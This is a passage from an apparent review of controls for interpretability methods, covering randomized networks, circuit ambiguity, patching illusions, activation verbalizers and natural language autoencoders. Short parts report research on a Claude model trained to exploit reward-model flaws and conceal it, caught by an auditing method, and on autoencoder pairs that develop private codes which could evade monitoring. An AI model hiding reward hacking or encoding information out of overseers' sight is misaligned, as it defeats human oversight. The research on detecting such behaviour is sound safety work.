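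They accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the map is complicated, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. Suppose a child learns the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child solves it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A failure would count against that explanation. On this view, a map is legitimate if it helps predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training.

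Sutter's experiment with new names fits this standard well, because it separated the random model from the trained one without any rule about linearity. Geiger and colleagues also stress that Sutter and colleagues had difficulty learning the maps they had proved to exist. The maps were hard to learn for the algorithm that stores the first symbol, but those for the equality judgements and for familiar names were learnable, so difficulty alone gives little protection.

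There are some principled reasons to require linearity. Each layer of a network starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction. A linear map also can't check whether d₁ and d₂ agree, for example, which keeps it from computing much of the algorithm itself. But networks may not store all their variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store the symbols of a sequence at different magnitudes, although they knew of no pretrained large language model with a non-linear causal variable. They say only that a focus on linear maps "can perhaps be partly motivated" and expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks. Sutter and colleagues found the linear results more convincing but couldn't justify that intuition formally. For now, linearity is a reasonable working assumption, but results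 that rely on it still need to be checked on new inputs and compared with a random network.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) describes a related danger in causal modelling. One of its characters predicts what will happen if a colleague sets a variable B to 5. When the result is different, she says he must have changed A as well, and she accepts the experiment only once its result matches her prediction. No experiment could refute her model under that rule. Training an alignment map until the swaps have the predicted effect carries a similar risk, so the score has to come from data that could have contradicted the algorithm.

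### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers can also start from the network instead of an algorithm. They look for a circuit, a subset of units and connections that by itself reproduces the network's behaviour on a task, and then try to interpret its parts. They usually measure the mismatch by circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers.

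Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether these criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained very small networks so that they could list every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, a simple logic function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits with zero error. An interpretation of a circuit assigns logic gates to its units in a way that is consistent with the activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

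Méloux and colleagues got the same kind of result when they started from algorithms. XOR can be computed as "at least one is true, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these require different intermediate steps. They tested two candidate algorithms on the XOR network and found that each had an IIA of 100% in some places and fitted several different groups of units. They searched directly through subsets of units, so restricting alignment maps to linear functions would not have removed the ambiguity.

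Explanations of the same thing can be compatible if they describe it at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues ruled this out by comparing only explanations of the same type for the same behaviour. The remaining explanations disagree about which intermediate steps the network computes or where it computes them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that similar studies of small random networks also found multiple incompatible explanations, and attributes the problem partly to redundancy. If several pathways in a network are each sufficient for an answer, an intervention can correctly identify one of them without showing that it is the only one, or even the most important one.

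It is unclear how far the XOR result applies to large models. Testing on thousands of varied inputs rules out more candidate circuits than testing on XOR's four, but a large model also has far more candidates. Méloux and colleagues think it reasonable not to require a unique explanation, only one that predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone control it. Anyone who accepts this must give up the stronger claim that a circuit shows how the network really works.

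### Dormant pathways

Even a successful intervention on a trained model can mislead. Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, often replaces all of a component's activations. To find where a model represents a particular feature, researchers replace only the part of the activation vector that lies along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

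If v is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

patched activations = b + (v·a − v·b)v,

where a and b are the activations for the two prompts. Suppose that a component has two activations, (x, y), and that A is about the Eiffel Tower while B is about the Colosseum. The value of x is 1 for A and −1 for B, but later layers ignore it. They do respond to y, and would output "Paris" if it were 1, but y is 0 for both prompts. Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2. Since a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0),

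patched activations = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

Patching along the direction v makes the model output "Paris", even though v doesn't store the city. Only x differs between the prompts, and it has no effect on the output. The patch turns that difference into a change in y, which does affect the output but is 0 in both prompts. Patching the whole component exposes the problem because it sets the activations to (1, 0), which leaves y at 0 and the output unchanged.

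Transformers have many directions like x. The blocks between a transformer's attention layers, called MLPs, expand the activations and then compress them again. In GPT-2 small, the compression goes from 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in practice on the indirect object task. Distributed alignment search identified a single direction in an MLP layer that appeared to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

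Makelov and colleagues found a related problem in fact editing, which changes a small part of a model's weights so that the model gives a different answer, for example about where a landmark is. Other researchers had noticed that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov's group showed that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so an edit can also succeed by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

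The paper does not reject patching along a direction. On the indirect object task, Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that faithfully represents the position of a name. It lies in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, which they consider less prone to the illusion. They confirmed the direction's role with further experiments on the components that use it.

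Developers of distributed alignment search published a reply in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, it argued that the illusions may come from how Makelov and colleagues evaluated the method, and that the conclusion depends on how one defines causality. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the paper it criticized.

The definition matters because the same arithmetic can be described another way. In the example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) both carry information about the landmark and both affect the output, but their effects normally cancel. On this description, the patch changes a direction that the model does use. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but they think it implausible that real models represent features this way, because nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange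 information would then have to contain such a cancelling pair. On either description, the successful patch doesn't show that the component normally affects the answer.

### Testing circuits against random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends extending its comparison with randomized networks to causal explanations. It names the formal circuit tests developed by Shi and colleagues (2024) as a forerunner of this idea.

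Researchers can compare a circuit with two kinds of random baseline. The first is a set of random circuits of the same size from the trained network, which shows whether the chosen parts do better than an arbitrary selection. Suppose a circuit reproduces the network's answer on 95% of inputs. If 20 of 99 random circuits do at least as well, the p-value is 21/100, and the choice of parts explains little of the circuit's performance. The second baseline comes from repeating the whole search on networks with random weights, which matters more when the search tries many candidates and keeps the best.

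Neither comparison can distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. The 85 XOR circuits all have zero error, so a test based on circuit error would give the same p-value to every circuit of the same size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting for results on random networks "a very low bar for interpretability" and recommends also testing an explanation against meaningful alternatives. For a circuit, this means finding an intervention for which two candidate algorithms predict different outputs and running it on the network.

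## Turning activations into text: controls without the activations

With probes, latents and circuits, a researcher still has to interpret numbers or diagrams. A verbalizer is a language model that takes in the activations of another model, called the target, and describes them or answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. But language models can answer many questions without any activations, so a correct answer may not depend on the target at all. The obvious control is to give the verbalizer the text that the target read and withhold the activations.

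### Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, usually needs no training. Suppose the target model has processed "United States" and a researcher wants to know whether its activations contain the country's currency. The researcher copies the activation vector at the last token, runs a second copy of the model (the verbalizer) on a prompt such as "The currency of X is", and replaces the activations at X with the copied vector. Researchers usually repeat this at every layer of the verbalizer, which gives one answer per layer, and count the method as correct if any answer is right.

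Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead trained the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers about them. Their method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), takes one layer's activations for all the input tokens and produces a single answer.

With either method, the verbalizer may answer "dollar" because the target's activations contain the currency, or because they contain only "United States" and the verbalizer supplies the currency from its own training. In the second case, the answer reveals nothing about the target except its input.

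### The text-only control

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports the control on six fact-retrieval tasks that earlier papers had used to evaluate verbalizers. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B each served as both target and verbalizer. For the control, the researchers gave the ordinary model the input text and the question. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. The scores for the two verbalizers are averages over activations from layers 1 to 15.

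| Task | Llama: LIT | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
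| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, neither method beat the control. On Llama, LIT did significantly better on the two athlete tasks and significantly worse on food. The activations may have helped with athletes, but LIT's training also taught it to answer briefly, which helps when only the first 20 tokens count.

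These results show a flaw in the benchmark. If a model can score 0.64 from the text alone, then a score of 0.64 from the activations is no evidence that the target model had retrieved the facts. LIT must still have got at least the country or the athlete from the activations, because its question doesn't name them. To find out whether a verbalizer can report more than the input contains, researchers need a test that a model can't pass using the input alone.

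### Rebuilding the input

The control does not show whether a verbalizer could work by recovering the text from the activations and then answering from it. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a passage from its layer-15 activations. They used this copy to reconstruct the fact-retrieval inputs, then gave an ordinary Llama the question and the reconstructed text, which could contain errors.

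The average over the six tasks was 0.64, the same as with the original text. With only one token's activations, the reconstruction was much worse. The best version of this pipeline averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes, which had one attempt per layer. With a single attempt, Patchscopes averaged about 0.10.

Recovering the text first can therefore work, at least with all the tokens, though the experiment doesn't show that LIT does this. The result also fits the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost always produce different activations.

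### When the two models have learned different facts

For a test that the input can't answer, Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They trained the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but not the verbalizer. There were three versions:

- In the first, the attributes matched what a person's name would suggest.
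- In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people.
- In the third, both the names and the attributes were made up.

LIT named the right country 72% of the time on the first version and 3% on the second. On the third, neither method got a single answer right on any attribute, although Li and colleagues had confirmed that the target had learned the made-up facts. In the shuffled version, the verbalizer was guessing from the names, since its answers agreed more often with the original attributes, which nobody had taught either model, than with the ones the target had learned.

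They then built a proper control test, with 200 made-up people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. When both the target model and the verbalizer had learned the facts, LIT averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35. When only the verbalizer had learned them, the averages were 0.27 and 0.37. A verbalizer that reported only what was in the target should have done no better than guessing when the target hadn't learned the facts, but both methods scored slightly higher than when it had.

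Unlike the result on the six tasks, this is a failure of the methods. It is less clear what it shows about the target's activations. A linear probe trained on them averaged only 0.25, so they may have contained little information about these facts.

### Activation oracles and text inversion

Verbalizers with broader training have done better on facts missing from the input. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains verbalizers on several kinds of task, including classification and predicting the tokens around an activation. These oracles can recover biographical facts that a target model learned in fine-tuning, even when the facts are not in the text and the oracles were not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. The zeros that Li and colleagues found therefore don't hold for all verbalizers.

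*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' other successes to "text inversion", in which the oracle paraphrases text it decodes from the activations. Most of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby tokens, so it is likely to learn to do this.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to design questions that text inversion can't answer. For their training data, a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. In one evaluation, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An earlier oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when given the activations of the last 50 tokens, better than the target model did when asked the same question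 with the full text. Its score fell to 1.26 when it was given only the last token's activations. A verbalizer can therefore beat a text-only control on a suitable question, and a poor score may only mean that the verbalizer received too few activations.

### Natural language autoencoders

Verbalizers such as LIT and the activation oracles have to be trained on tasks with known answers, which exist for only a small part of what a model might represent. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method from Anthropic that needs no such answers. A similar design appeared independently in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the target:

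- The verbalizer receives a single activation vector, inserted into a fixed prompt in place of a word's vector, and writes four or five short passages describing it.
- The reconstructor contains only the target's layers up to the one under study. It reads the description and tries to produce the original vector.

Untrained copies write nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The two then train together to minimize the average of

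|h − R(V(h))|²,

where h is the activation vector, V(h) the verbalizer's description and R the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error and a penalty for drifting too far from the style of the warm start.

The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

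1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean vector).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The warm start typically scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Scoring a description by reconstruction partly answers the objection to earlier verbalizers. The reconstructor receives only the description and has to recover one particular vector from it, so general knowledge is not enough for a good score. A high score shows that the description contains information from the activation.

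That information may still be about the input. A verbalizer that copied out the text would also get a good score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some sentences quoted word for word. The descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, so they can't copy longer texts in full, but a reconstructor may not need the whole text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, with no description, and it scored 0.64. The autoencoder they compared it with, which received the activations at 12 positions, scored about 0.8. A short piece of the input was therefore enough to reach most of the autoencoder's score.

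The score is also indifferent to whether the description is true. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of descriptions, such as one that swaps "a recipe" with "a passage about dogs". If the verbalizer applies σ and the reconstructor first undoes it, then

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),

and the error is exactly the same, although the descriptions of recipes and dogs are now false. Only the warm start and the penalty favour the true version. Šekrst and Geld make this point in general terms: successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, which is different from describing it correctly.

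### What the original tests compared

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation from a conversation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five tasks. They used the tasks only to compare autoencoders with one another, not to show that the activations were necessary.

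Other tests checked whether the descriptions relate to the target's behaviour. In one, a system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. They took this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may work like an instruction, in which case the experiment shows a causal connection but not that the state is a belief.

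The strongest comparison was an auditing task. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. They then taught it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause of this behavior without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not help, even though they were trained on the same kind of general text.

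The verbalizer in this task started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned the facts in the documents. Li's verbalizers produced facts from their own weights in the same situation. An auditor may not mind, because the audited model has learned the same facts, but the result doesn't establish that the activations contained them. A stronger test would take activations from a Haiku 3.5 that had not been trained on the documents and give them to the same verbalizer.

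### False statements in the descriptions

The descriptions contain many errors. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of the statements about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting true statements from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes.

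They found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that with standard training, descriptions become more useful for predicting behaviour but also contain more and more unsupported details.

Other researchers tested directly whether training corrects falsehoods. They used Anthropic's code to train two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had a normal warm start. For the other, they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. A judge model then checked the claims in each autoencoder's descriptions against the text:

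| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Reconstruction score after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accurate claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Joint training nearly closed the gap in reconstruction but corrected almost none of the false statements, and it made the normal autoencoder less accurate. This is close to what the relabelling argument predicts. Correct information about the last word of the text probably contributed too. Claude almost always quoted that word correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and an autoencoder trained only on the last paragraph of each normal summary, which deals with that word, reached 0.67.

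Training does remove text that takes up space without helping. When the researchers added a sentence to every summary demanding the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. These experiments used one small model and relatively little data, and even the normal autoencoder was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. But they show that descriptions can be almost entirely false and still get a high reconstruction score.

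### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*) measured how much the reconstruction score of a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B depends on individual claims in the text it generates. The autoencoder scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and mismatched activations, and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Dingeto then changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably lowered the score.

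The true share is probably higher, because in a check the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the score held up under paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend much more on the general topic than on the details.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar split by using a reconstructor to choose between descriptions. It selected an activation's own description over another activation's in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it selected the original only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), about 1.5 standard errors above chance. The experiment assumed that the verbalizer's own description was true, which is doubtful given the error rates above, so some pairs may have contained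 two false descriptions.

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can use. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial datasets. A separately trained reconstructor given the same descriptions still relied on the true claims, but not on most of the coded wording. The larger autoencoders show little sign of such codes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated descriptions into French, the reconstruction score fell only slightly, and paraphrasing had a similarly small effect in Denamganaï's experiment.

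Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. Using it throughout training made the descriptions vague, but using it in a short final phase substantially improved their accuracy.

### Tests that need more than the text

The clearest evidence that these verbalizers report more than the input comes from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, each copy to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They then gave all three copies the same prompts, which contained none of the words, and used a verbalizer trained only on the original model to describe the copies' activations. A copy's own secret word appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of prompt positions, and another copy's word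 at no more than 2.8%.

The text and the verbalizer were the same for all three copies, so the difference must come from the activations. The auditing task lacked this comparison. The task here is also easier than Li's test with made-up people, because the verbalizer only has to name a common word active in the target, whereas Li's had to produce an unfamiliar fact.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the input in another way, by combining activations for three words of an analogy into one vector. At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the fourth word, and control analyses indicated that the verbalizer had not inferred it from the other three.

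A text-only control also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B infer a blogger's age, an essayist's native language and the period of a book. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either. The descriptions therefore revealed information that was in Qwen's activations but missing from its answers about the text. However, someone who only wanted to know the author's age would get a more accurate answer by giving the text to a stronger model.

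*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, in which an agent predicts whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. In one of its many cases, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The agent saw the transcript and, in some versions, could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions, and replacing the agent with models from two other companies didn't change the result.

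The answers came from running the model on the edited prompts, so this benchmark avoids the flaw of the fact-retrieval tasks, which could be solved from the input alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, better verbalizers won't fix the failure.

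No published study seems to have trained a natural language autoencoder on a randomly initialized network. Such an autoencoder could well get a respectable reconstruction score, because random networks preserve their input and the warm start teaches the verbalizer to summarize text. It would be more useful to compare the descriptions of the trained and random networks and see which statements appear only for the trained one.

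## Design features the failures share

The methods in the previous sections work in very different ways, but many of their failures look alike. The table compares them and ends, for contrast, with two methods that passed: the plain gradient and a method from *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), which identifies concepts by whether each activation is positive or negative.

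| Method | What researchers degraded | What stayed nearly the same | Likely cause | Control in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | Weights of the higher layers | The map | Its backward rule returns parts of the image | No |
| Integrated Gradients on images | Weights, from the output down | The outline of the object | Multiplication by the input | No |
| Probes | The encoder's training | Accuracy on tense, number and parts of speech | Activations identify the words, and the probe learns the rest from its labels | In some early papers |
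| Attention heatmaps | The attention weights | The prediction | The encoder spreads information across positions | No |
| Sparse autoencoders, random language model | The language model's weights | Auto-interpretability scores | A consistent code for each word | Once, on a one-layer model, where trained and random differed |
| Sparse autoencoders, frozen parts | The decoder or the encoder | Some benchmark scores | The other part still learns, and there are many latents to choose from | Only against random directions |
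| Non-linear alignment maps | The language model's weights | Perfect scores on swaps | The map computes the algorithm | For linear maps |
| Patchscopes and LIT | Access to the activations | Accuracy on fact retrieval, or better | The text is enough to answer | No |
| Natural language autoencoders | The truth of the summaries that start training | The reconstruction score | False text can still identify a vector | No |
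| Plain gradient (passed) | Weights, from the output down | Very little | | No |
| Sign patterns (passed) | All weights | 0, 0 and 11 of 175 concepts in three models | | Yes |

The last column can't show that running the control early prevents failure, because researchers are less likely to publish a method of their own that fails. Chen and colleagues did publish such a result. A random dictionary detected fine-tuning as well as their trained one did, so they reported that the detection was not evidence about the trained latents and decided not to call it a sparse-autoencoder signature.

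### Input that reaches the output

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a given structure in a network's activations comes from the input data, the model's processing or the minds of the researchers. In seven of the nine failures, the input supplies much of the result. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the image, and Guided Backpropagation partly rebuilds it. Language models with random weights retain information about the input words, which is enough for probes, sparse autoencoders and non-linear alignment maps. Both kinds of verbalizer can get high scores by recovering the input text.

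The other two failures need different explanations. An attention heatmap misleads because the vector at one position can hold information about words at other positions. The partly frozen autoencoders read a fully trained language model, so their scores don't come from information about the input that an untrained network preserves.

Leakage doesn't always cause failure either. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the input when it explains text, yet its word scores changed when researchers randomized the network. The sign-pattern method is another exception. Nalagatla and colleagues give the model one word at a time and record the sign of each activation. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they take 50 example words and score every activation by

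(1 + |p₁ − p₂|) / 2,

where p₁ is the share of example words that make it positive and p₂ is the share among all other words. An activation that is positive for 80% of animal words and 30% of other words scores 0.75, their threshold for detecting a concept. In the trained models, almost every concept had at least one activation that reached it.

A random network also gives "cat" and "dog" consistent signs, but the two words' signs match only by chance. For 50 words with random signs, p₁ has a standard deviation of √(0.25/50) ≈ 0.07. The best of 2,560 activations will typically be about 3.5 standard deviations from the average, which gives a score of about (1 + 0.25)/2 ≈ 0.63. The random models scored 0.60 to 0.68 on average. The method passes because it tests for something that different words have in common, which a code for individual words doesn't provide.

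The control used only one random seed per model, and it randomized the word vectors along with everything else. Nalagatla and colleagues also applied the method to the trained word vectors alone and found between 163 of 171 and 175 of 175 concepts, depending on the model. The concepts therefore depend on training, but the layers above the word vectors may add little. A stricter control would keep the trained word vectors and randomize only those layers.

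In the same paper, the authors plotted all the activations across the layers and saw a diamond-shaped lattice for every prompt. The lattice also appeared in random models of language, images and sound, so they stopped interpreting the overall picture and examined activations one at a time.

Researchers can measure leakage directly. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains neural networks that model the Earth system, applies Integrated Gradients to a trained network and five randomized copies. It compares the trained network's maps with the random networks' maps, the random networks' maps with one another, and both sets with the raw input. If the random maps resemble the input as closely as the trained ones do, the resemblance gives no information about training.

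### Components that can answer on their own

Probes, sparse autoencoders, alignment maps and verbalizers all add a trained component to the network under study. This component can learn the task from its own training data or already contain the answer. Six of the nine failures involve such a component. The exceptions are the two saliency methods and attention heatmaps.

Some methods with a trained component pass these tests. Part-of-speech probes did better on BERT's middle layers than on random networks, researchers could use linear alignment maps to identify which of two algorithms a network had learned, and a verbalizer recovered secret words that were absent from the prompts. How much the component can do without the network matters more than whether a method has one, and researchers can test this by withholding the network's contribution.

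*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) tests whether a 200-word description of a transformer is enough to rebuild the model by writing its weights in code, without computing them from task data. An AI agent that writes code might solve the task without the description, so the control omits it. On language tasks, the predictions of models rebuilt from descriptions correlated with the originals' predictions at 0.74 on average, compared with 0.51 for the control. The descriptions therefore account for the difference of 0.23.

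The two groups differed far more on algorithmic tasks. The models rebuilt from descriptions had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while the control models had 2,043 times as many. An agent without a description could apparently still solve the tasks, but it built very different models.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude, asks Claude to work out a network's task from its weights and uses untrained networks as a control. Every prompt allows "untrained" as an answer. If Claude confidently names a task for an untrained network, it is relying on its expectations rather than the weights. Another control reorders the units inside each hidden layer. This doesn't change the network's behaviour, so it shouldn't change a faithful reading either. Claude found this control almost trivial to pass.

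### Searching many candidates

The salmon study and the random BERT both produced false positives because the analysts tested many candidates without correcting for multiple comparisons. Selection also helps the frozen autoencoders, because sparse probing can choose the best of 73,728 latents for each concept. Patchscopes benefits in a similar way when a correct answer from any one layer counts as a success.

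*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about structure in models trained on biological data and reported them all. About 40 results were at least in the expected direction. Roughly 27 of these survived their main null control, and fewer than 15 survived a stricter one. Reporting only the 40 would have exaggerated the evidence for structure in the models.

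Selecting the most interpretable latents can't explain the high auto-interpretability scores, because Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents at random from each autoencoder, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* sampled 200, excluding only those that were almost never active. Saliency methods return one map for each image and class, so researchers don't have a similar pool of latents to search, though they can still choose which maps to print.

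A method that searches for the best result can also pass a control test. The sign-pattern method looks through thousands of activations for the best one, but it repeats the search for 100 random sets of 50 words, so the random sets have the same chance to benefit. In the trained models, the best activation for a random set scored above 0.63 to 0.65 only 5% of the time, while the average for real concepts was 0.85 to 0.88.

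### Plausibility and scores that ignore behaviour

Guided Backpropagation produced sharp pictures, and attention heatmaps often highlighted words that a person would choose, so people may have accepted these explanations because they looked right. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that 44% had evaluated explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, which tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it reflects how the model works.

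Plausibility is a better explanation of why people believed some of the methods than of why the methods failed. Probes and alignment maps had numerical scores on held-out data, so nobody had to judge them by eye, but they failed because those scores were also high for random networks. People do judge plain gradients and Grad-CAM by eye, and both passed the original test on photographs.

Many of the scores also don't measure how the network uses its activations. Researchers can compute a probe's accuracy, an auto-interpretability score or an autoencoder's reconstruction error without running the rest of the network.

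Methods can also fail when the score measures behaviour. The score for an alignment map depends on the network's outputs, yet it reached 100% on random language models. The 85 circuits for XOR all reproduced the network's outputs exactly. Conversely, the sign-pattern method passed the random-weights control even though its detection score ignores behaviour.

### What a list of failures cannot show

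All five features come from methods already known to have failed, so the list can't show that any of them predicts failure. A trained component, for example, would not predict failure if 80% of failed methods and 80% of successful ones had one. Adding two methods that passed provides some counterexamples but not a failure rate.

The successes are also a selected group, because papers whose new method passes are easier to publish than papers whose new method fails. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, randomized the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and found that its new saliency maps changed more than those of all the baselines. Whether a method passes can depend on the setting, since plain gradients changed drastically on photographs but not significantly on chest X-rays.

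A useful sample would include methods regardless of how they did on randomization tests. One possible starting point is Moshkovitz and colleagues' set of 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% of them, or roughly 475, propose new methods. Researchers could draw 100 of these at random and record which of the five features each method has before running any tests. They would then apply every method to trained networks and randomized copies, and use a fixed rule to decide which methods fail.

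Suppose half of the 100 methods have a trained component. If 30 of those 50 fail, compared with 15 of the other 50, the failure rates are 60% and 30%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.3 × 0.7/50) ≈ 0.095,

so the difference is more than three standard errors. With only ten methods in each group, the same rates would differ by about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence.

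People would have to code the features carefully. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about the papers, and it agreed with human readers on 88% of a random sample of 25 answers. That is adequate for a rough survey, but this error rate could hide a real difference between the groups. The 56% of papers that claim to evaluate faithfulness also wouldn't count as passes, because the researchers recorded the claims without judging the tests.

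### When many explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a deeper cause for the failures, which statisticians call non-identifiability. An interpretability method selects an explanation from a set of candidates because it fits data from the network. If several incompatible candidates fit equally well, the choice depends on something other than the data, such as the starting point of a search. The XOR circuits that Méloux and colleagues found are an example of such candidates.

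The paper treats an explanation e as a simpler model that should answer questions about the network, including what would happen after an intervention. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

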